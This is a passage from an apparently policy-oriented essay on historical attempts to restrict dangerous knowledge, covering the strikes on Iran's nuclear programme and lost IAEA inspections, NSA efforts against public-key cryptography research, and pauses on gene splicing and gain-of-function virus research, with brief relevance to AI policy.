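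The strikes may have done more harm to Iran's ability to turn enriched uranium into a weapon. Vilches Arguello (2026) summarised an assessment by Albright's institute in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. The institute found that American and Israeli strikes had wrecked critical facilities and killed people central to the nuclear effort. Killing experienced designers removes tacit knowledge that bombing an empty hall would leave intact. But Iran had spent years training scientists, and before the strikes Messmer (2024) predicted in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* that they could rebuild the programme "fairly quickly". The deaths may make that forecast wrong if few other people in Iran have the same skills, but outsiders don't know how many do.

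The second round of attacks also had far worse consequences than the Osirak raid. Iran retaliated against Gulf states, and its targets there included data centres. The Associated Press reported that by June, Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz was helping to keep fuel prices high around the world, and a drone attack on Kuwait's main airport had killed one person and wounded dozens.

### Estimates of the delay

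President Donald Trump has insisted that the June 2025 strikes "obliterated" the programme. His own officials gave varying estimates of the damage. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in early July the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, estimated one to two years. Grossi thought that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

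Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding whole plants, Grossi about restarting a few cascades, and Albright's institute about what the bombed plants could still produce. How long Iran would need to build a first bomb is a separate question, which depends mainly on whether it can reach its 60% enriched uranium, whether it has a few hundred centrifuges somewhere safe, and how much of its weapons work survives. An analyst who assumes Iran has both the uranium and the centrifuges will estimate a far shorter delay than one who assumes it has neither, even if they agree on the damage at Natanz. The leaked assessment was also made in haste, and the governments that ordered the strikes had an interest in a high estimate of the delay.

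For the known plants, the longer estimates have held up better. On 27 October 2026, sixteen months after the first attack, Grossi told the UN Security Council that "we have not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities (PTI, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). Iran may be unable to rebuild them, or it may see no point in rebuilding where Israel can bomb again. In the second case, it may still be able to build elsewhere.

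Washington's later conduct is hard to reconcile with the word "obliterated". A major reason Trump gave for going to war in 2026 was to deny Iran the ability to develop nuclear weapons. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in October Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity, and that it was not clear exactly what Vance meant.

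Estimating the delay also requires knowing when Iran would otherwise have had a bomb, and nobody knows that. Messmer noted in 2024 that, according to US intelligence, Iran had not yet decided to build a weapon. If it was never going to build one, the strikes removed the option but did not delay a bomb. They may also have made Iran more likely to decide to build one. Messmer warned before the attacks that a strike would strengthen the Iranians who wanted a bomb, much as the 1981 raid had hardened Saddam's resolve.

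### The loss of inspection

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025, but inspectors later returned to part of the programme. In September the two sides agreed on inspection procedures. Iran cancelled that agreement after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. Iran never let them into the damaged facilities.

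The February attack ended even this partial access. It came two days after a round of American–Iranian talks in Geneva that Grossi had attended to advise on verification. Between the attack and early June, inspectors visited only Bushehr. Later in June, Grossi said that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)), but by mid-November Iran still had not let anyone into the bombed plants.

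Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. Western governments answer, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no technical or nuclear safety reason keeps inspectors out and that Iran cannot suspend its obligations. They have the stronger legal argument, and the IAEA agrees with them. But Iran's refusal was still a foreseeable consequence of attacking. Iran was admitting inspectors to its enrichment plants until two days before the first strike, and had agreed to show them the new one. Since then it has had a practical reason to refuse, because inspections that confirm where the uranium is would also show attackers where to bomb.

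### Out of action or out of sight

Supporters of the strikes can point out that Iran is not known to have enriched any uranium since June 2025. Iran said late that year that it was not enriching, according to the Arms Control Association. Few attacks on a nuclear programme have shut down so much working capacity at once. In the last month before the attack, Iran produced about 36 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. At that pace, it would have added some 600 kg by November 2026. It could not have kept up that pace for long, because it was using up its 20% feed much faster than it was replacing it, but the stock of 60% uranium would have kept growing.

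A satellite image from January 2026, published with Murphy's explainer, shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. Iran may have put up the roof to salvage equipment or to hide a repair. In February the IAEA reported activities at both Natanz and Fordow whose purpose it could not confirm. Grossi's October statement suggests he had not seen enough by then to call the activity at the sites rebuilding.

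Critics of the strikes worry more about what satellites can't see. The figure of 440.9 kg was reliable when the IAEA calculated it, since inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. Nobody has checked it since, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks. On the day the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". In early 2026 the IAEA noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was still there.

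The uninspected enrichment plant may be in those tunnels too. In November the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the tunnel network. Iran says the plant was attacked, and the Institute for Science and International Security judged in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) that the tunnels had suffered heavy damage, so the uranium and any machines there may be hard to reach. The institute also named another tunnel complex, Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge programme.

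The more dangerous part of the programme can stay hidden even when the known plants are out of action. There is good evidence that Natanz and Fordow have stopped producing, but this is a poor guide to how far Iran is from a bomb, because a few hundred centrifuges in a tunnel would be enough to finish enriching the existing stock to weapons grade. In the 1980s inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme while they were still visiting its declared sites, and in Iran they no longer have access even to the declared sites.

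Inspectors could settle much of the matter by opening the Isfahan tunnels, weighing the uranium containers and sampling their contents. More satellite pictures are unlikely to settle it. If about 441 kg is there, the strikes did not scatter the stock, and the world has lost only time. If some is missing, Iran could have moved it at any point since June 2025. A visit to the fourth enrichment plant would show whether it is empty, destroyed or operating.

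The centrifuges would be harder to account for. Inspectors could compare the wreckage with Iran's production records, but they have been unable to verify those records at the workshops since 2021. Uncounted machines would matter less if Iran diluted its uranium enriched to 60% or sent it abroad. But in November 2026, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country under any deal with the United States (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

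## Public-key cryptography, 1970–1981: a secret discovery made again in the open

Public-key cryptography is a method of encryption. Unlike a hidden stock of uranium, it has no weight or location, and a mathematician who understands it can write it out again from memory. Britain's code-breaking agency, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), discovered it first and kept it secret. Its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), then tried to restrain academics who were doing similar work in public.

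The agencies had serious reasons for wanting secrecy. They read foreign governments' messages, which they could do only while those governments used weak ciphers. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that published research might help others to attack American codes, some of which still ran on equipment designed soon after the Second World War.

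### How public-key cryptography works

A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, usually a long number. Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver needed the same key, so somebody had to deliver it secretly before they could communicate. Armies used couriers for this, but strangers on a computer network have no such service. Public-key cryptography gives each person two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it.

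The method depends on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering the primes from their product is impractical if they are large enough. RSA, the best-known public-key system, works this way. In a toy version, the receiver makes the keys in four steps:

1. Choose two primes, 3 and 11, and multiply them to get 33.
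2. Subtract one from each prime and multiply the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. Choose a number that shares no factor with 20, such as 3, and publish 33 and 3 as the public key.
4. Find a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. Since 3 × 7 = 21, the private key is 7.

To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, which gives 27,512,614,111, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 31, but to work out the private key also needs the 20, and has to split 33 into its primes to get it. Splitting 33 is easy, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

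The same keys can produce a digital signature. To sign the message 4, the owner raises it to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. Anyone can cube 16, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which confirms that the signer knew the private key.

A related method, now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, lets two people create a shared key over a line that others can hear. Each raises the same public number to a secret power, divides by an agreed prime and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and divides by the prime again. Both get the same remainder, which is the shared key. An eavesdropper would have to work out one of the secret powers, which is impractical when the numbers are large.

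### Two discoveries

James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, proposed "non-secret encryption" in a classified report in January 1970. He showed that it was possible in principle but had no practical method for doing it. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a 22-year-old mathematician at the agency, found a method that was essentially RSA. Their colleague Malcolm Williamson worked out the key exchange in 1974.

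Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea of public-key cryptography and the key exchange in November 1976. Ralph Merkle, who later joined Hellman as a doctoral student, had independently devised a cruder way for strangers to agree on a key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed with RSA, which Scientific American described in August 1977. Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

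| Result | At GCHQ | In public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2–3 years |

GCHQ kept its papers classified until December 1997, but for the last twenty years the secrecy mostly concealed who had made the discovery first. Ellis died less than a month before the release. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

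The intervals in the table are roughly how long secrecy delayed each result, since GCHQ could have published it immediately. They are short because the problem was visible outside GCHQ. Banks and computer companies were starting to send valuable data over networks, and anyone who thought about it could see that delivering keys was difficult. Researchers working on the same problem found the same results independently, as often happens in science.

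GCHQ also made little use of its lead. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the cryptographer Schneier argues that people working on military security did not notice the problems of business and personal communication. The British did not see their invention as a way to manage keys, and they did not think of digital signatures. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that many people feared impostors would make non-secret encryption unusable. Digital signatures, which the open researchers had thought of, partly address that problem.

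The NSA was no more enthusiastic. In internal talks in July 1981, an NSA lecturer complained that public-key cryptography (PKC) would need keys of about 1,000 bits, that a single transmission error would ruin a whole message, and that anyone could pose as the sender. The lecturer was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future". The agency later used the RSA technique to exchange keys in its secure telephones.

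### The 1977 letter and the Constitution

By its own account, the NSA "hunted diligently" for a way to keep cryptography out of the public domain. Some of its staff wanted to use the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which required a licence to export weapons, cipher machines or technical data about them. If publishing a paper counted as exporting technical data, researchers would need a government licence to publish.

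In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer made this argument in a letter to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer gave only a home address and did not mention the NSA. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The NSA's declassified internal history supports this finding, but also shows that he had been promoting the idea inside the agency.

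According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. He also told Hellman, as Hellman remembered it, that the university would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer advised against letting Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, present their papers, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. On 10 October Hellman gave their talks while they stood on the stage with him. The government took no action.

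Any prosecution would have faced a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, stopping a publication before it appears. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed prior restraint on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. The office thought the government might lawfully require authors to submit papers for review if it defined the requirement precisely and gave them procedural safeguards. The same constitutional doubts would apply to a ban on publishing AI algorithms.

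Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, disagreed with the opinion, as did lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department. Inman pointed to a 1978 case in which a federal appeals court had upheld the rules against a company that exported missile data. But the court had read the rules narrowly, and the Justice Department replied that blueprints for military equipment were different from cryptographic ideas. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) records that the opinion stayed unpublished for almost two years, until a subcommittee released it in 1980. During that time, researchers worried about rules that the Justice Department had told the government were partly unconstitutional.

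### Secrecy orders and research grants

The government had clearer powers over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency could have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. In spring 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. Wallerstein reports that Davida risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone except federal agents how it worked. Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received another order for an inexpensive voice scrambler.

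Both sets of inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months. It withdrew Davida's in June, after the NSA realised the material had already appeared in print. Inman called that order a bureaucratic error by middle managers. He had approved the Nicolai order himself, although his staff disagreed about it. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes a declassified account in which one senior official objected that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The NSA dropped the Nicolai order on 11 October, explaining that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived", according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

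Neither device was a public-key system, so even successful orders would not have suppressed the most important discovery. The law covered only people who applied for patents. Inman said that if Davida had published in a journal instead, there would have been no question of a secrecy order.

Secrecy lasted much longer when the inventor worked for the government. In 1980 the NSA still had secrecy orders on six cryptologic inventions from the 1930s. William Friedman, an Army cryptologist, had invented or co-invented four of them. The Army considered two more of his inventions so sensitive that it never applied for patents. Friedman could not sell his work elsewhere, and in 1956 Congress paid him $100,000 in compensation.

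The government could also have tried to suppress the research by withholding money, since it paid for most open work on cryptography. But the National Science Foundation (NSF), which awarded many of the grants, would let the NSA comment only on the technical quality of proposals. The NSA had reviewed the proposal that led to RSA and raised no objection. According to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

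In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his new proposal, because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify the results, and complained to the press. The NSF approved the grant in December, but required Adleman to show it any results that might need classification and to wait up to sixty days for a decision before publishing them.

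### Voluntary review

Inman first sought a law, and the NSA's lawyers drafted a bill that would let a new board restrict sensitive cryptologic information for up to five years, with prison for offenders. The agency's historians call the draft "basically dead on arrival" because Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade and research. Inman then turned to persuasion, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up a study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

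The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it recommended a trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency could ask for changes or delays, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would remain free to ignore the result. Hellman voted for the plan. Only Davida dissented, arguing that voluntary review could be a first step towards compulsion.

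Many researchers complied. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists. By the time of Wallerstein's 1982 account, the agency had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial share of a field that published fewer than a hundred a year. It raised security concerns about two and settled both to everyone's satisfaction.

The scheme improved relations, but there is little evidence that it suppressed much. Authors who intended to defy the NSA had no reason to submit, and the reviews began after the main results were public. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as journals, because other people would already have a paper when the NSA read it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein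 doubted that it would transfer easily to other sciences, because few had such a small community and an agency so competent to judge each paper.

### Why some secrets lasted longer

Some methods of breaking ciphers stayed secret for longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. By 1974 its designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that works out a key by tracking how small differences between messages pass through a cipher. They strengthened DES against the attack. After consulting the NSA, which already knew of it, they kept it secret. Eli Biham and Shamir published the attack in 1990, and four years later Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, disclosed that the team had already known about it. That lead of about sixteen years is more than twice the longest interval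 for public-key cryptography.

The difference probably arose because many people needed a way to deliver keys, while few outside the agencies spent their careers attacking ciphers. DES was public, but its resistance to the attack did not reveal what the attack was.

The NSA also had more success shaping standards than silencing authors. Its historians acknowledge that the agency and IBM compromised on a 56-bit key for DES. IBM had wanted 64 bits and the NSA 48, according to Corrigan-Gibbs. Using eight fewer bits than IBM wanted cut the work of trying every key by a factor of 256, and the NSA achieved this without stopping anyone from publishing.

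Public-key cryptography was much harder to contain. The central idea fits on a page, and a reader can check it with pencil and paper. It requires no scarce material like enriched uranium, and little of the tacit knowledge that took bomb designers time to acquire. When Rivest, Shamir and Adleman offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, 7,000 people asked for it. Hellman noted that researchers who could not publish a paper would give a hundred talks about it first.

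Inman later said that the damage to intelligence had been smaller than he feared, but he attributed this to low demand for encryption rather than to the restraints. Few people outside governments bought strong encryption at first, so most foreign traffic stayed readable. By 2014, after thieves had stolen parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, Inman said that in hindsight he would have asked how quickly researchers could get encryption into use to protect such information. Using encryption well takes more skill than understanding it. Hellman observed that people still choose bad keys and make other mistakes that let intelligence agencies read their messages.

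## Two pauses in biology: gene splicing in the 1970s and virus enhancement since 2012

Three years before the NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments, and the colleagues agreed. Biologists had just learned to splice genes, which means joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and some feared they would accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Since 2012, scientists and the US government have repeatedly paused research that makes viruses more dangerous. Such research is harder to suppress than a nuclear programme because many universities have the equipment, but it is easier to suppress than cryptography, which can be done with pencil and paper.

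### The moratorium of 1974

Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer pioneered gene splicing in 1973, and within a year another experiment had put a gene from a higher organism into bacteria. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), that experiment encouraged entrepreneurs and strengthened fears that genes for cancer or drug resistance might cross between species and escape from a laboratory.

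In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small committee of leading biologists at MIT. Their open letter, which Science published on 26 July, asked researchers to pause experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. *Asilomar Conference* explains that the request covered only the most dangerous experiments. The committee also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draft safety rules. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary one in the history of science.

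About 150 scientists from several countries, along with lawyers and journalists, attended the conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the risk. NIH turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of containment. These ranged from P1, which required little more than ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which covered dangerous or human genetic material and required the equivalent of a military biological warfare laboratory.

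The moratorium lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar and 23 months if it ended with the guidelines. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, uses the longer count but shows that biologists made good use of the time. Teams at Harvard and Cambridge University found much faster ways to sequence DNA. Har Gobind Khorana's group at MIT built an artificial gene from chemicals, a project that had taken 24 junior researchers nine years. Laboratories had better tools when splicing resumed than in 1974, so the moratorium probably delayed the applications of splicing by less time than it lasted.

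### Cambridge closes the door for seven months

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the riskier gene-splicing work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban all such research in the city. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a narrower, three-month "good faith" halt to experiments at containment levels P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported.

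Three Harvard Crimson articles differ on how long the halt lasted. *Testing ‘God’s Law’* gives an extension of three months, an older article gives four, and *Town-gown relations* describes a six-month halt that stretched to nine. In early February 1977, seven months after the first vote, the council voted to let the research proceed, which fits the four-month extension best.

In the meantime, the council had handed the question to a board of seven residents, including a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. Cambridge Day reports that none of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides like a jury, and agreed in December that the work should go ahead with added safeguards. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council had adopted their recommendations. The council's ordinance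 combined the federal guidelines with local conditions, such as a written manual of procedures for each institution. Harvard had meanwhile begun to press for federal control of the rules, largely because of its friction with the city.

### Three groups and one hormone

By the time the guidelines came out, several laboratories thought they could make bacteria produce human insulin. People with diabetes were then injecting insulin from cattle and pigs, so whoever succeeded would have the first important commercial product of gene splicing. Stern follows the three strongest groups. William Rutter and Howard Goodman ran one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Walter Gilbert ran another at Harvard. The third was Genentech, a company that Boyer and the venture capitalist Bob Swanson had founded shortly before NIH published its rules. Genentech paid chemists at the City of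 Hope medical centre, near Los Angeles, to do much of the work.

The university groups copied the insulin gene from natural genetic material, while Genentech's chemists built theirs from scratch. Academic biologists had good reason to prefer copying, because they could learn how genes work by studying a natural gene, whereas a synthetic one was useful mainly for making the hormone. The NIH guidelines, however, did not cover splicing with synthetic DNA. This exemption made little difference for rat genes, which the university groups could study in an ordinary building with extra precautions, but copying human genes required a P4 laboratory, and few of those existed anywhere.

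UCSF was the first to have trouble with the rules. In January 1977 its researchers tried to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria, using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH's advisory committee had approved but not yet certified. Rutter stopped the work when he learned that the carrier was uncertified. The group repeated the experiment in April with a certified carrier, succeeded and published the result. It did not mention the first attempt in the paper or at its press conference, and Science revealed the violation about six months later. Stern leaves open whether the researcher who broke the rule knew he was doing so.

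Gilbert's group made bacteria produce rat insulin by the summer of 1978, and then wanted to repeat the experiment with the human gene. Biogen, a new biotechnology firm that Gilbert advised, paid for four researchers to spend a month at Porton Down, a military research centre in England. After doing much of the work, they discovered that their starting material had been contaminated before they travelled, and they did not have time to start again. Alex Ullrich, who had done the UCSF rat experiment, went to France, where the containment rules were slightly looser, to work at a site owned by the drug company Eli Lilly. His materials were contaminated too, on the way there.

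Genentech's researchers could work in a rented warehouse in South San Francisco. They practised on somatostatin, a human hormone simpler than insulin, and first got bacteria to produce it in August 1977. NIH had turned down a request to fund that project. On 24 August 1978 the Genentech and City of Hope team made human insulin in bacteria. Lilly soon signed an agreement with Genentech and put the insulin on sale in 1983.

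### What the restrictions cost

The dates put rough limits on how much each restriction could have slowed the race:

| Restriction | Groups affected | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium and wait for guidelines, July 1974 – June 1976 | All | At most 23 months |
| Cambridge halt, July 1976 – February 1977 | Harvard | At most 7 months |
| Wait for a certified carrier, January – April 1977 | UCSF | About 3 months |
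| P4 rule for human genes, 1978 | Harvard and UCSF | One failed trip each |

These figures can't simply be added together. Gilbert's group at Harvard, for example, probably lost much less than seven months to the city's halt. The group still had no insulin gene to work with for much of 1977, after the halt had ended, and Gilbert replaced the student responsible for splicing at the end of the year.

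The P4 rule is the restriction most likely to have changed who won. Stern thinks that if the work at Porton Down had succeeded, Gilbert's group might have produced human insulin at about the same time as Genentech. They might have finished a few weeks earlier in their own laboratory, with no journey to prepare for and no fixed date to leave. Ullrich would have lost in any case. Harvard may therefore have lost the race because of the rule, but the rule delayed the first human insulin from bacteria by weeks at most. It probably did not delay the medicine, because Harvard's method was much further from large-scale production than Genentech's.

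Even this may overstate the rule's effect, since Genentech might well have won with no rules at all. Stern attributes Genentech's success to its having one goal, whereas university laboratories also had to train students and answer scientific questions. Keiichi Itakura, who led the chemistry at City of Hope, recalled that after somatostatin, building the DNA "was not the risky part".

Gilbert and Ullrich responded to the restriction by relocating, which means continuing the work where the restriction does not apply. Genentech had a substitute, another route to the same result that the restriction did not cover. Iraq also substituted when it turned from a reactor to uranium enrichment, but it had to develop the new route after losing the old one, whereas Genentech was already using its alternative when the restriction began to hurt its rivals. Relocation was slower than it looked because it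 required a willing host and a safe way to move fragile materials.

The university groups obeyed the P4 rule, even though companies were paying for their insulin work by then. Complying meant leaving the country, which was inconvenient and expensive, and they could have tried to hide the experiments instead. Their compliance is better evidence that the rules worked than anything that happened in the development of insulin.

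### Why the first pause counts as a success

People usually praise Asilomar as a case in which scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone was harmed, agreed to pause, and wrote rules that let them continue safely. NIH relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience and the feared epidemics did not occur. The episode also persuaded many people that scientists could govern themselves.

By that standard the pause was a success, but the scientists wanted to do gene splicing, not suppress it, and had asked one another only to wait for a conference. A promise to wait is much easier to believe than a promise to give up a field permanently. Each laboratory could also expect its rivals to be waiting, because few groups had mastered the technique and any that started early would have had to publish its results to get credit for them.

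The safety benefit is harder to judge. If the early experiments were never as dangerous as people feared, the moratorium prevented nothing, though nobody could have known that in 1974. Most of the scientists at Asilomar were molecular biologists who stood to gain from the research, which is a reason to be wary of their verdict on their own rules. The UCSF violation also shows that a race could strain those rules within a year of their publication. The rules for commercial work were even less settled. Lilly and Genentech started on insulin before federal guidelines existed for producing such organisms on a large scale, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983).

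### Bird flu and the funding pause of 2014

In 2011 scientists announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu in the laboratory so that it could pass between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe or virus a new or stronger ability, such as infecting another species. Supporters hope it will help them recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

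Flu researchers around the world voluntarily stopped such experiments in early 2012, by which time the altered virus already existed. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they resumed in January 2013, and the US government issued new rules the following month.

The argument revived in July 2014, after staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mishandled dangerous pathogens in a series of accidents. On 17 October the White House announced a pause in federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter oversight, told Scientific American that the pause was "really excellent news".

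The pause was weaker than it sounded. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* did not cover most testing of natural viruses and allowed exceptions for urgent public health or national security needs. The US health department, HHS, stopped work it paid for under contract, but asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. In NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014), Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a leading flu virologist at the University of Wisconsin, said he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about those in progress.

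Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. That left 11 on hold. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, and a new review procedure replaced it. Officials had still not decided what to do about a handful of the flu and MERS studies, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

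The best-known dispute about work abroad concerns coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, which NIH supported through a grant to the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance. In 2016, NIH managers sent EcoHealth's proposed experiments to a committee, which decided that the pause did not apply to them. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained emails about the decision and described them in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The emails are evidence that the definition left room for argument, but they do not show that the pause drove American research abroad, as the P4 rule had driven Gilbert and Ullrich.

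### From the 2025 order to the 2026 policy

The COVID-19 pandemic made the subject far more political, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and certain other countries, and to suspend it elsewhere until they had a new policy. NIH began doing both in June.

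By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), a health campaign organisation, counted at least 22 that dealt with tuberculosis, a disease that kills more than a million people a year. An NIH letter listed 172 more awards for possible suspension. NIH specialists had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but the agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, put them on the list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's reply that its staff should have submitted every project that might fit the definition, without first deciding which ones did. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) and other organisations objected in a letter that the orders had stopped standard experiments that researchers had done safely for over forty years.

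That spring the health department also halted research at the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick in Maryland, one of the few laboratories in the world that can work at the highest level of containment. Fox News reported that the halt followed repeated safety incidents, so it was a separate decision from the executive order. The laboratory studied how to treat and prevent diseases such as Ebola, and could take detailed medical images of infected animals under maximum containment. Members of Congress stressed how rare this ability is in a letter from the Office of Sen. Van Hollen. They also asked about a later reorganisation and reports that the laboratory's parent institute was giving less priority to biodefence, according to the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney. Closing the laboratory reduces the risk of an accident there, but it also sets back research on treatment and prevention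 that few other laboratories could do.

The U.S. government issued the replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or a revived extinct one, if the result could do serious harm to society. It also bans funding for mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. A researcher whose project might come close to what the policy bans needs a review by a new independent body. A university that violates the policy can lose its current federal research money and its eligibility for more for up to five years.

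The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a planned start in mid-November. As of early December, no agency appears to have issued guidance. The suspensions of 2025 stay in force until both the guidance and the review body are in place. The temporary pause on the tuberculosis projects among them has already lasted well over a year.

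### Drawing the line

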